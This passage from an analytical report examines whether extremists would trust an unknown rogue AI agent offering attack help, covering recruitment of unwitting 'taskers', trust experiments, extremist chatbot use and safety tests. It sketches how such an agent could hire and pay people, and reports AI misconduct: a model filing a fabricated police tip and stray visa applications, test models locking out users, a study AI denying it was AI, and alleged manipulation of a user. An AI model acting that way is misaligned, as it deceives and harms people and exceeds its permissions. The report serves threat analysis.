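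Recruiting strangers online would be even cheaper for an AI agent than it is for Russia. The Legion had about a dozen members, and military strikes killed three of them in 2015 and 2016. A software handler could hold many conversations at once, and strikes could not kill it, although its operator or hosting company might shut it down. If one in 1,000 people accepted an offer (an invented rate), 100,000 messages would produce 100 recruits, but the messages would also reach informants and people who would report them to the police.

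Paying recruits would be harder for a rogue AI agent than for Russia, which has a state budget. The agent would have to earn or steal money and then get it to people. If it managed that, people who work for cash might not care much that it isn't human, since many of Russia's recruits took money without knowing where it came from.

The virtual planners' standing is the hardest thing for an AI agent to copy. Hussain had moved to Syria and joined the group, and he had the backing of a known organisation. His followers thought his approval had religious weight. An agent that openly described itself as an AI system would have no such standing. If it pretended to be a human member of a movement, it would face the same suspicion as any other unknown account.

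An AI handler would share some of the planners' weaknesses. They had trouble judging distant recruits, were unfamiliar with the planned attack sites, and could not help when something went wrong. Sir Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in comments reported by OCCRP that the criminals Russia hires are unreliable and that the authorities usually catch them. A more capable handler would still depend on the same kind of people.

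### Hiring people who do not know the purpose

A person who does not realise that a task is part of a crime has no reason to worry about police decoys. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers an AI agent that hires such people, whom he calls "taskers", through ordinary online labour platforms. The agent needs an account and a means of payment. It can then divide a plan into small jobs, each legal and unremarkable in itself, and give them to different taskers.

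Under the principle of the innocent agent, criminal law treats a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime almost as a tool and holds the planner responsible. Krook cites an old English case in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. Unaware of the poison, she ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders, but not his wife, of murder.

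The principle works less well when the planner is software. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot have criminal intent. Its user may have asked for something lawful, and its developer may not have foreseen what it would do. Krook argues that if the taskers also knew nothing, nobody may be liable for the crime. He proposes stricter liability for users, taskers and developers. Under existing law, taskers who suspect a crime and choose not to ask may be liable through wilful ignorance.

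Krook's paper is a legal argument and does not test whether people would take such jobs. His scenarios assume that a human user is involved, whereas a rogue AI agent might have none. That would widen the gap in responsibility, but the tasker's legal exposure would still depend on what they knew.

The best evidence that people will work for AI agents at all comes from the marketplace RentAHuman. In December 2026 its website advertised that "AI agents can now hire people in the real world" and listed more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries. Suggested jobs include inspecting a shopfront, collecting a package and documenting an event. Human customers can post jobs too. Krook quotes a February 2026 request from an AI agent for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona.

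The number of profiles indicates interest rather than completed work, since people can register out of curiosity and never do a job. Krook also notes that some users call the site a scam. Even so, many people apparently have no objection in principle to taking an errand from software.

Their willingness does not necessarily mean they trust the software. RentAHuman holds the customer's payment in escrow until the customer approves the work, so a worker can rely partly on the site and not only on an unknown agent. Someone who knowingly agrees to commit a crime cannot complain to a lawful marketplace if the client cheats. Criminal markets have offered their own payment protection, but buyers and sellers on Hansa trusted its payment system while the Dutch police were running the site.

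### Why errands say little about mass killing

The step from a paid errand to mass murder is much larger than the step from one errand to another. A courier may not know what is in a package, which can spare him guilt and fear of a sting, but someone who opens fire on a crowd knows what he is doing. The money would also have to outweigh the prospect of death or life in prison, and for most people a few hundred euros plainly would not.

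Some of Russia's agents moved from simple tasks to explosives, but their cases don't show that gradual escalation usually closes this gap. The agents who went furthest are also the most likely to attract a serious investigation. Suppose 1,000 people take a small photography job, the handler later asks all of them to commit arson, and ten agree. If police arrest only those ten, everyone in the case files will have gone from a harmless task to arson, and escalation will look very effective even though it failed with 99% of the recruits.

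Some of Russia's operations did put many lives at risk. According to ICCT, three Ukrainians blew up railway tracks in eastern Poland in November 2025, trying to derail trains, and one train narrowly missed the damaged section. At least one of the three reportedly had a longer relationship with Russian intelligence and had taken part in an earlier failed attack. A handler who had just found a stranger online would have no such history to rely on.

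However, not everyone involved in a plan to kill many people has to agree to killing. Taskers might carry out lawful errands without knowing their purpose, and perhaps only one person would have to agree to kill. Paid errands are reasonable evidence about whether people would help unknowingly. The virtual planners' recruits are a better guide to whether someone would agree to kill, because they knowingly did so on the word of someone they had never met. They did it for a cause they already believed in and an organisation whose name they knew.

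## Experiments on whether people trust AI partners

People need little trust in software to take a paid errand from it, but they would need a great deal to tell it about a planned attack. No experiment has tested whether people would share such plans with software. But researchers have measured how ordinary volunteers treat AI partners, both when the volunteers think the partner is human and when they know it is a machine.

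### Competence, goodwill and secrecy

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of AI systems that flatter their users, measured "performance trust" and "moral trust" separately. These correspond roughly to believing that a partner is competent and that it means well. A plotter also needs a third kind of trust, the belief that the partner will keep a secret. For example, a well-meaning friend may report the plotter to stop him from ruining his life, and a genuine rogue AI agent may leave records that a hosting company later hands to the police.

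In the threshold rule for trusting an unknown contact, competence raises B, the value of the contact's help, and warmth raises C, the value of the contact's company. Whether someone shares a secret depends most directly on q, the chance that the contact is a decoy. An experiment can therefore show that people like and rely on an AI partner without showing that they would tell it about a crime.

### A week with a hidden AI partner

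In romance-baiting scams, fraudsters befriend or court someone online for weeks, then steer them towards a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether a language model could do the befriending. They recruited volunteers through a university and its networks. Of the 32 who enrolled, ten withdrew for reasons unrelated to the study, leaving 14 women and eight men from 12 countries.

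Each volunteer exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI running on Anthropic and OpenAI models that have since been replaced. The other was a person from the university with six hours of training. Both followed the same general plan and kept the conversation platonic.

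At the end, the volunteers rated each partner. The AI scored higher on every scale, but not all the differences were statistically significant.

| Scale | Example of what it asked about | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Being able to confide in the partner | 0.004 |
| Connection | Feeling less lonely after talking | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | Expecting the partner to keep promises | 0.076 |
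| Trust in online conversation | Feeling comfortable sharing personal details | 0.085 |
| Overall trust | Average of the scales | 0.007 |

The AI's lead was clearest on the scales closest to goodwill. The question closest to secrecy, about sharing personal details, belongs to the scale with the weakest result. No question covered whether the partner would pass information to anyone else.

On the last day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the 22 volunteers (about ten) and the human 18% (about four). Gressel and colleagues give no significance test for this difference. Because the same people answered both requests, the p-value depends on how many agreed to both. An exact test for paired answers gives about 0.03 if all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, but about 0.18 if none of them did. The partners also recommended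 different apps and gave different reasons. More than half the volunteers turned the AI down, although installing the app would have taken little effort.

Volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI. They may have trusted it more because it was more attentive, rather than because it seemed more honest. Real scammers have far more practice and much stronger incentives than the human partners, who were doing the job as part of their working day.

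Some volunteers briefly suspected the AI, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all decided it was human. One asked it directly whether it was an AI and believed its denial. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 identified the right one, and one wrote that they couldn't believe their "new friend wasn't real."

Gressel and colleagues attribute this accuracy to hindsight. But guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the volunteers must have noticed real clues that they had explained away or ignored. Choosing between two partners is also easier than judging a single stranger. Someone who expects decoys would have reason to look for such clues from the start, though recognising that a contact was software would not tell him who was running it.

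### Deception that users do not notice

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied people who knew they were using AI but did not know that the researchers had tampered with it. Each of the 303 participants completed three tasks with an AI assistant, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. The assistant might favour one candidate because of a hidden instruction, or leak private information.

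Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among people who got only one warning, at the start, 8.6% said yes or were unsure, and 2.7% correctly described what had gone wrong. The share who noticed something rose to 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work. These rates are approximate because the paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups. The paper also reports that 85 of the 303 people (28%) noticed an attack, which is higher than any of the group rates, perhaps because each person had three chances to notice one.

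Participants who noticed the deception had started out trusting AI slightly less than the rest, averaging 3.68 out of 5 against 3.96, and were more likely to have had a bad experience with it. Participants' confidence in their ability to spot problems made no measurable difference. Some who missed the deception trusted the assistant more after a warning, because they took the warning as a sign of a well-run system.

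Unlike a plotter approached by an unknown agent, the participants had delegated work to a tool that the researchers supplied, so they were thinking about finishing the task and not about who controlled the assistant. The low rates show how much people miss when they have little reason for suspicion, but they are weaker evidence about people who already fear informants.

### What people tell a machine

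Some people tell a machine things they would hide from a person, because they don't expect a machine to judge them. An early test, described in the 2014 conference paper *It's Only a Computer*, used an animated on-screen interviewer to ask volunteers about their mental health. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues told half the volunteers that the interviewer was automated and the other half that a person in another room controlled it. Separately, they varied whether a person actually controlled it.

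The analysis included 154 people. Those who believed the interviewer was automated reported less fear of being judged than the others (average scores of 16.5 and 18.6) and less effort to make a good impression. Whether the interviewer was actually automated affected neither result. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, cite another 2014 paper from the same project, in which people who believed the interviewer was automated also disclosed more personal details. By this logic, someone who thinks he is talking only to software may speak freely even if an officer is reading the conversation.

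More recent findings are mixed. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports on surveys that included questions about money, crime and violence. Most people who answered a follow-up survey said they were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), five of 15 participants felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they did not feel observed or judged, but some participants gave shallower answers.

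Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, did not find that people were more willing to disclose health information to a chatbot than to a doctor. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others do not. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 for a doctor in person, 4.23 for a doctor online and 3.85 for a chatbot. The difference between the chatbot and the online doctor was not statistically significant, and people felt no less inhibited with the chatbot.

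That comparison was weak because many people in the online-doctor group also thought they were dealing with a machine. On average, they rated their agreement that they were doing so at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 5.9 in the chatbot group. Alsaad and colleagues suggest that when the stakes are high, worries about trust outweigh the relief of not being judged. If so, an extremist planning an attack should be more guarded with an AI than a patient would be.

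All these studies concern embarrassment more than punishment. A patient may hide a symptom because he fears the listener's judgment, and talking to a machine can remove that fear. A machine may not reassure a plotter who is proud of his plan and cares only about who else will hear of it.

### What an AI label changes

People tend to find a partner or text a little less appealing when they are told they are dealing with AI. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that British adults judged content less accurate when it carried an AI label, though the label had little wider effect. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), patients' satisfaction with medical messages was 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale when they believed AI had written them.

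People also feel less close to a partner when told it is AI, but they still feel some closeness. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students answer questions and read a partner's replies. Students or a Google language model had written the replies in advance. When the questions were personal and the students believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI (4.48 on a nine-point scale) than to real humans (3.85). Describing the partner as AI lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, whoever had written the replies. Students who were told their partner was AI still felt about a point closer to it by the end of the conversation.

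An AI label seems to do even less to reduce a partner's influence. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no reduction for written policy messages. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested labels in live conversations, in which a chatbot argued for a policy to 1,500 British adults. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label, which is practically the same. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, so the label added almost no information.

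A third group also learned that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them and to hide that aim. The chatbot's effect on this group fell to 6.3 points. These participants argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they did not end it early. After the compulsory part, they wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no label.

This is the most useful of the label studies for judging a plotter's choice, because it separates the effect of a partner being software from the effect of its purpose. If the pattern carries over to plotters, learning that a contact is software would change little, while suspecting that it works for the police would matter much more. Even so, participants who knew for certain that the chatbot had a hidden purpose, which a plotter usually only suspects, kept talking and moved some way towards its view.

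### Indirect evidence about secrecy

Lucas and colleagues came closest to testing secrecy itself. They asked 24 members of the US National Guard, recently back from Afghanistan, about three symptoms of trauma. The soldiers answered on an official form that went into their military records, on an anonymous form, and in conversation with an animated interviewer. On average, they reported 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous form and 0.79 to the interviewer.

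The anonymous form did not produce many more admissions than the official one, which suggests that fear of the record was not the main obstacle. Lucas and colleagues attribute the interviewer's advantage to its ability to build rapport. But a sample of 24 could easily miss a real effect of anonymity, and the interviewer also worded its questions differently. When they used identical wording with 126 serving and former soldiers, the interviewer's advantage over the anonymous form was smaller, at 1.21 symptoms to 1.05 (p = 0.08).

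The researchers also told the soldiers that nobody was watching and that the recordings would stay within the team, so the soldiers could trust the people in charge without forming any view of the software. Extremists dealing with an unknown AI agent would have no comparable institution behind it to trust.

*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), based on users' own accounts, found that a chatbot's apparent empathy led some of them to expect stronger privacy and security. That inference is mistaken, because a chatbot can reply sympathetically regardless of who can read the conversation. The finding suggests that people can confuse the three kinds of trust, even though they are logically separate.

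Some criminals use AI heavily but still worry about who might be watching. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from scam operations, all of whom reported using ChatGPT daily. Insiders also described strict orders to avoid certain other models for fear of government surveillance. However, they were using AI as a tool and did not have to decide whether to trust an agent that had approached them.

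### Safe volunteers and harmless requests

No participant in these experiments risked prison or was selected for hostility to the state, and no partner asked for help with a crime. The volunteers therefore differ greatly from extremists, including the attackers who have confided in chatbots.

The romance-scam volunteers had particular reasons to feel safe. Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, and the volunteers had agreed to have their chats recorded. Anyone unwilling to leave a record would probably not have signed up. The study could show whether people grew fond of a partner, but it provides little evidence about whether they trusted it to keep a secret from the authorities.

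The low stakes also limit what we can conclude from the 46% figure. A person could easily accept an app from a partner and refuse the same partner's help with an attack, without trusting it any less. Suppose a volunteer valued pleasing a new friend ten times as much as he minded the trouble of a useless app. He should agree unless he thought the chance of a bad outcome was above 91%, whereas the plotter in the earlier examples would refuse at anything above 10%. The volunteer's ratio, like the plotter's, is invented.

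Low stakes can hide differences in how much people trust different partners. Kleinert and colleagues included a game in which students could entrust money to their partner, but dropped it from their analysis because 47.4% of the students handed over the maximum.

### An experiment closer to the question

Researchers could raise the stakes without involving extremists or crime. Volunteers might earn money by solving puzzles and receive an offer of help from an unknown partner. Some partners would report any volunteer who accepted their help, and that volunteer would lose most of his earnings. The researchers would explain this rule to the volunteers. They would vary the share of partners who report and whether they described the partner as a person or an AI system.

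The experiment would mainly measure how high the share of reporters must be before people stop accepting help. If genuine help were worth €2 and a reporter cost the volunteer €8, people following Coleman's rule would stop at 20%. If people stopped at 20% with human partners but not until 30% with AI partners, they would be taking more risk with AI than the payoffs justified. Some groups should not see the share, as in Evans and Krueger's trust game.

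The same game could test the three kinds of trust separately. The partner's puzzle-solving record would represent competence, a share of the volunteer's winnings would give it a reason for goodwill, and the chance that it reports would represent secrecy. A survey beforehand could measure volunteers' distrust of government, to see whether distrustful people respond differently to an AI partner.

The study would have to be much larger than the romance-scam experiment. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 40% to 30%, it would need about 350 people in each group. Its safeguards could follow those of Gressel and colleagues, who obtained approval from an ethics board, screened for distress, checked the messages daily, set rules for stopping a conversation, and afterwards gave participants a full explanation and the option to delete their data. The partners' messages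 should be brief and identical, so that the experiment measures people's caution without teaching anyone how to overcome it.

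## How extremists use and distrust AI systems

Unlike the volunteers in these experiments, extremists have good reason to worry about who can read their conversations, but many of them use AI anyway. The evidence of how they use it comes from their own publications, interviews with former fighters, and cases of people who talked to a chatbot before an attack. Almost all of it concerns commercial products that wait for the user to start a conversation, whereas a rogue AI agent offering help would contact the extremist first.

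### What pro-Islamic State guides say about AI

Islamic State supporters were writing about the risks of AI by August 2023, when a pro-Islamic State technology group published a guide to privacy when using it, according to *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools* (Kozlowskyj, 2025). On 15 April 2025 the Qimam Electronic Foundation, an outlet that specialises in online security, released "A Guide to AI Tools and Their Dangers" in English and Arabic. According to *AI Through the Lens of ISIS* (Marzuk and Green, 2025), the guide has little technical depth but shows deep concern about privacy, warning that AI systems collect large amounts of personal data, which could leak or help governments with surveillance. Alice, which published the analysis, sells protection against the misuse of AI and so has an interest in presenting the threat as serious.

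*Voice of Khorasan*, the English-language magazine of the Islamic State's Afghan branch, has been more enthusiastic about AI. One issue called knowledge of AI an individual religious obligation, like prayer or fasting, according to Harici's *ISIL orders supporters to master AI as a ‘religious obligation’*. A later issue, which Politico reported on in February 2026, advised readers to get to know AI "before it knows you too well". It recommended chatbots for private research but warned that personal information given to them could be traced back to the user.

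The magazine also told readers not to ask chatbots for formal religious rulings. This would hinder an AI handler, since some recruits had sought religious approval from virtual planners. Another issue compared the models of several large companies and criticised some of the companies for alleged links to the Israeli military, so its writers cared about who owned a system as well as what data it collected. A rogue agent could say that it has no owner, but readers would have no other evidence of this.

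Avi Jager, who also works for Alice, sees the magazine's endorsement as a remarkable change, because some earlier jihadist writers had argued that using such tools could be un-Islamic. The 2023 guide suggests that the change was more gradual. In NewKerala's *Islamic State Issues AI Safety Guide to Evade Surveillance by Security Agencies* (2026), an official of India's Intelligence Bureau said the warnings were issued because security agencies were closing in and many operatives had been careless with technology. If he is right, the repeated warnings are a sign that supporters were not being as careful as the warnings advised.

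Supporters also have reason to doubt the people who give them security advice. From 2016, the Electronic Horizon Foundation was the main pro-Islamic State outlet for this advice. Bolpagni (2025) recounts in *Islamic State Information Technology* that in November 2019 a user accused an Egyptian intelligence agent of exploiting the outlet's official account. In March 2022, a hacker broke into one of the outlet's servers, exposed its users to the authorities and published its administrators' personal details. Trust in the outlet fell, and it stopped publishing that year.

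New material under the same name appeared in August 2025 on one of the Islamic State's own websites. Bolpagni could not establish who had written it, but thinks the group may have hosted it to restore the outlet's reputation. Supporters had to decide whether to trust an account whose operator they could not identify, and the main evidence in its favour was a recommendation from an organisation they knew. An unknown AI agent would need a similar recommendation to gain their trust.

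### What supporters and fighters do

Ordinary supporters seem keen on AI. Fortune (2025) reports that in November 2025 someone on a pro-Islamic State website urged others to make AI part of their operations and praised its ease of use. In June 2026, Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, which works against online threats, described more systematic use in a piece for GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology. They found jihadist Telegram channels devoted to teaching AI, which also covered AI-enabled surveillance. On another platform, Islamic State supporters discussed "dark" language models and asked for advice on using them.

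Moonshot also observed sovereign citizens, who deny that the government has authority over them, sharing prompts and links to their conversations and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Some promoted "Freemanbot", a chatbot made for the movement. These users may be less afraid of exposure because much of what they want is legal argument.

Of these observations, the discussion of dark models is the most relevant to unknown AI agents, because people who use a dark model may not know who runs it. Some supporters dealt with this by asking one another. Moonshot did not publish how many people asked, how many used the models, or how many avoided the subject.

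Much more detailed evidence comes from north-east Nigeria, where Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions, one of which is Islamic State West Africa Province. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both factions used well-known American and Chinese chatbots for help with weapons, planning and the review of failed operations. One former member said they asked the AI whenever they did not clearly understand something.

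The fighters evidently trusted the chatbots' competence. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one told Juelich, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Another said that after losing 60 men in one battle, his group had learned from AI to send fewer fighters on some attacks. So commanders were willing to act on a chatbot's advice when their men's lives depended on it.

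But people they already trusted had introduced them to the technology. Former members of the Islamic State faction described foreign jihadists who came to train selected commanders between 2023 and 2025. One session included about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The rival faction learned from other jihadist contacts. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users could ask these outside trainers for help.

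Both factions also set up specialist AI teams, with between five and 20 members according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves and had to pass their questions up the ranks. This may have been for security, or to keep a scarce and prestigious tool in the commanders' hands. Either way, an unknown agent that contacted an ordinary fighter would have been outside his organisation's normal channel for using AI.

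Juelich's evidence is interview testimony, with no computer records to check it against. She does not measure how much AI improved the factions' abilities or claim that it enabled attacks they could not have carried out without it. Accounts differ about when she did the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner gives 2025 and 2026. ASIS says most of the AI use the men described took place in 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved a lot since then.

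The fighters' position was also unusual. A record on an American company's server is probably less of a threat to an insurgent in a remote camp than to a teenager in Europe whom local police can arrest the same day. The insurgents had little to lose from exposure, so under the threshold rule they could use a chatbot even if they thought somebody was probably watching.

### Tests of chatbots and a count of real cases

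Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, has tested how chatbots respond to requests a terrorist might make. In July 2026 it published results for 27 models, after sending them more than 2,300 requests based on real cases. About 32% of the requests produced usable information, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). In October it reported that three in five of the more than 130 models it had tested failed. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). A model could therefore fail even if it refused nearly every request.

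Dexter Ingram, a former State Department counterterrorism official, notes in *The Handler Was the App* that the July tests used single requests in English and covered only 26 of 151 identified uses. They show little about long conversations, in which a user might come to rely on a chatbot. For this reason, *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, calls for safety tests of longer and escalating conversations.

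A plotter would gain less from an unknown agent if an ordinary chatbot already supplied part of what he wants. The agent would then be worth only what it could add, such as money, materials or another person's help. If a chatbot gives the plotter in the earlier example, whose threshold was 10%, half of the help he needs, the extra benefit from the agent falls by half and his threshold drops to about 5%. Stricter safeguards would make commercial chatbots less useful to him, which would push his threshold back towards 10% and make an unregulated agent more tempting.

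An agent that agreed to every request could also look suspicious. Members of Fascist Forge assumed that anyone who spoke openly of lethal violence was a federal agent, and people used to chatbots refusing requests might similarly suspect that law enforcement was running any software that offered to help with an attack.

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a list of real incidents. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) puts the total at more than 30 public cases of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence in which AI gave operational assistance. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, though this does not mean that AI caused the deaths. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW he doubts that AI alone will make attacks more successful.

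As evidence about trust, the list has the same weakness as the court records of stings, because it leaves out plotters who avoided chatbots for fear of surveillance.

### Attackers who talked to chatbots

The best-known case of a would-be attacker confiding in a chatbot predates ChatGPT. Jaswant Singh Chail, a young Englishman with a mental illness, created a companion called Sarai on Replika, an app that lets users design an AI friend. In the exchanges Krook quotes, Chail told Sarai on 5 December 2021 that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. When he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this "very wise". It later assured him that he would succeed.

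On Christmas Day, 20 days after that first admission, police arrested Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, in the grounds of Windsor Castle. The judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he committed the crime. The court could follow his thinking in his own words from the record of the conversations, but that record had not led anyone to stop him during those 20 days.

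Chail had designed Sarai himself and talked to it at length, so he never had to judge a stranger's offer. His case shows how freely an isolated person may speak to software he regards as a companion. It is much weaker evidence of how he would have treated an anonymous account that wrote to him first and proposed an attack.

The Pirkkala case in Finland is an example of an attacker consulting a chatbot rather than confiding in one. DW reports that a 16-year-old wrote a manifesto with the help of ChatGPT before stabbing classmates at his school in May 2025. Attackers write manifestos for other people to read, so using a chatbot to draft one is weak evidence that he trusted it with a secret. But he used it before the attack, when a suspicious reader could still have raised the alarm, so he either did not expect that to happen or did not care enough about the risk to stop.

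Investigators can learn things from chatbot records that a suspect never told another person. An expert told a British parliamentary inquiry in late 2025 that court filings increasingly include logs in which suspects ask for bomb-making instructions, ideological approval or justifications for an attack. Questions that look innocent may also matter. DW reported that the man suspected of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in California in 2025 had asked ChatGPT about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a dropped cigarette. After the event, investigators can thus get from logs some of what they might have learned from an informant, although security agencies often keep the details to themselves.

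An American lawsuit describes something closer to an AI handler. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, had been using Google's Gemini chatbot for shopping lists and travel plans during a divorce. In September 2025 he drove, armed, to a storage facility near Miami airport. His father alleges that Gemini had convinced him that it was conscious and that federal agents were holding it captive, and had sent him to intercept a truck carrying its robot body. No truck came, and Gavalas killed himself three days later. Google says Gemini repeatedly identified itself as AI and referred him to a crisis line. The allegations were unproven when Ingram wrote about the case in July 2026.

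Gavalas did not belong to an extremist movement, and he seems to have been badly deluded. His case is still relevant to people who fear informants, because the lawsuit alleges that the chatbot told him he was under federal investigation. Ingram, who compares the chatbot's alleged methods to those of an intelligence officer, thinks this gave Gavalas a reason to trust only the chatbot. If so, his fear of the authorities made him depend on it more.

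### When the AI system informs

Someone who tells a commercial chatbot about a plot may be reported before anyone seizes his phone. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that human reviewers would look at conversations in which its systems detected plans to harm others, and that it might refer a case to the police if the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. This policy leaves the company considerable discretion, and it may not report someone whose plans are vague or months away.

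Pressure on companies to report more has grown since then. In February 2026 an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting at a school in British Columbia. According to DW, the province's government intends to sue OpenAI for failing to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. ISD wants companies to develop interventions beyond refusing requests and closing accounts. A company that did not report a user's violent activity last year may therefore report it next time.

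The software may also act on its own. In safety tests that Anthropic published in May 2025, researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to tools such as email, told it to take initiative, and confronted it with serious wrongdoing by its users. It sometimes locked the users out of computer systems or wrote to journalists and law enforcement. In one fictional case, it emailed American health regulators about falsified drug trial data. Such tests are deliberately extreme, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also describes stress tests in unusual scenarios. The results therefore do not show how often a model would report anyone in normal use.

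The abilities that would make an AI agent useful to a plotter, such as sending messages, making payments and hiring people, would also allow it to report him to the police. An ordinary chatbot usually has no way to contact them.

One AI model has already contacted a police force without being asked to. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

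*Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), a bdnews24 article based on BBC reporting, describes an Anthropic agent's fabricated tip as probably the first case of an AI system giving false information to a police force. A spam filter caught the tip, and no homicide investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the department called unacceptable. The US State Department said an Anthropic agent had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications.

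The model contacted the police while performing a routine task, and its developer did not notice for ten weeks. It was not informing on a user, and nothing suggests that it meant to help or mislead an investigation. Still, someone who gave a similar agent sensitive information could not be sure that it would keep the information private, or that what it passed on would be true. False tips also give police a reason to ignore AI-written reports, so a plotter would face less risk from an agent that reported him.

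A rogue agent would have no company reviewing its conversations for threats, but it still would not be safe for extremists to work with. It might report wrongdoing, a tendency Anthropic saw in its tests, or betray a human partner to protect itself. It would also leave records, as the OpenAI agents did in July 2026.

The threshold rule needs a small change to allow for this. If q is again the chance of a decoy, and r is the chance that a genuine agent exposes the plotter, whether deliberately or through its records, the total chance of exposure is

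q + (1 − q) × r.

Suppose the risk from police decoys (q) is 5% and the risk from genuine agents (r) is 10%, both invented numbers. The total risk is 14.5%, so a plotter with a threshold of 10% should refuse, although the risk from decoys alone would not have deterred him. A perfect test for decoys would not help him, because the 10% risk from genuine agents would remain.

### From a familiar product to an unknown agent

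Many extremists are willing to use AI, but this does not show that they would accept help from an unknown agent that approached them. Someone who opens ChatGPT knows which company runs it, has probably used it for harmless things, and can ask about one part of a plan without explaining the rest. An agent that offers to help with an attack has already brought up the crime and made the first move, as an undercover officer might.

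The way groups have adopted AI also suggests they would be less likely to work with an unknown agent. Boko Haram's commanders learned about chatbots from jihadists they had reason to trust, and Islamic State supporters asked one another about dark models. In both cases, people relied on other people to introduce or explain the software. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that terrorist groups will continue to prefer familiar technology, relying overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and widely available platforms.

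However, people who confide in commercial chatbots already ignore a serious risk, because a large company keeps records, answers court orders and may call the police. If Chail did not think about who could read his messages to Sarai, he might not have thought about who was behind an unknown agent either. Someone who does think about who can read their messages may even prefer an unknown agent to a commercial chatbot. The guides warn that commercial AI may be used for surveillance, and *Voice of Khorasan* also objects to some of the companies on political grounds. An agent that claimed to have escaped from such a company might appeal to readers who accept those warnings.

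Dass told DW that lone attackers have, to a certain extent, moved from virtual planners to chatbots for support, though he does not think AI has replaced humans. People used to asking software for advice may find an agent's offer less strange than they would have a few years ago. This could happen even if they never decide the agent is trustworthy, because experiments suggest that some people expect less judgement from a machine.

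The agent might not have to approach strangers without an introduction. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, asked why a group able to build a terrorist website would not also build a terrorist chatbot. Freemanbot shows that members of a movement will promote a chatbot made for them. A rogue agent recommended in the same way would gain much of the trust it lacked as a stranger. However, the history of the Electronic Horizon Foundation shows that supporters can come to suspect even their own movement's outlets.

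The stronger evidence is against assuming that extremists who trust chatbots would also trust an unknown AI agent. Extremists have mostly shown confidence that chatbots give useful answers. They have seldom had to decide whether an AI system that contacted them was working for the police, though this decision would be harder to avoid if security services used AI personas. An organised group would probably ask its existing contacts about the agent before relying on it, but someone like Chail, who was already telling a chatbot what he planned to do, might have no one to ask.

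## Could security services pose as AI agents?

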